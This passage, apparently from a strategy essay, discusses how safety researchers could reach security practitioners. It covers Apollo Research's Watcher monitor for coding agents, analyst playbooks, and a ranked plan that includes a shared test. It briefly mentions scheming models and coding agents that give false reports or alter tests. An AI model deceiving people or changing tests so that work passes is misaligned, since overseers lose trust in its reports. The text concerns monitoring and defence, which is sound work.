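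Practitioners have other reasons to be sceptical. Vendors have sold them "revolutionary" AI products for more than a decade, and many did little. A scheming model may sound like science fiction next to ransomware, which could stop their employer's business tomorrow. Their employers also decide what they work on, and will more readily pay for training that helps them comply with a regulation or pass an audit. Even someone who accepts the danger may see nothing they can do about it, because a company that rents a model can't retrain it.

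Longer arguments about catastrophe probably won't overcome these objections. Apollo instead describes its product, Watcher, in terms that security staff already use, calling it "a mix of MDM and EDR for coding agents". (MDM, or mobile device management, lets administrators control settings on employees' devices.) Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* adds that Watcher can send its findings to a customer's SIEM, the software where analysts already read alerts. Analysts can use these findings without first deciding what they think about superintelligence.

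Training courses are another way for safety researchers to influence what is sold, because a course that helps staff with compliance can also teach them to recognise a misaligned agent. There is little evidence that such courses change anyone's priorities, and most of it comes from people who run them.

Researchers could also propose small changes to the instructions that analysts follow. For example, they could suggest that Elastic add a step to its guidance on AI agents. An analyst who finds no planted instructions or malicious add-ons would compare the session with others that used the same model and report the behaviour to the developer.

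### What a small group could change first

Over the next year or two, a small group's best opportunities are probably in this order:

1. **Build a shared test.** A few researchers could publish a first version within a year, because Apollo has already worked out much of the method and nobody has to approve the work. Government buyers, insurers and auditors could then use the results. The group should start with false reports and altered tests, since developers already complain about them.

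2. **Prepare a joint method for investigations.** Writing it would take months, and METR, Redwood Research and CrowdStrike have all worked on the same case. It ranks second because the group can't use the method until a company has an incident and lets it in.

3. **Change one government contract.** A single agency could try out the requirements on a small project within two years. This could reach more vendors than a joint investigation would, but public purchasing is slow and the contract would need a test to refer to.

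4. **Win over security professionals.** A vendor could add a line to its guidance in an afternoon. Changing what a whole profession regards as its job will take much longer, and may depend more on the next serious incident than on anything researchers write.

5. **Start another company.** A new firm would need investors, engineers and customers before it influenced anyone, and would compete with checks that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own agents. An existing company can act much sooner. Apollo, for instance, could add deception to Watcher's default session monitor and publish how many customers leave it switched on.
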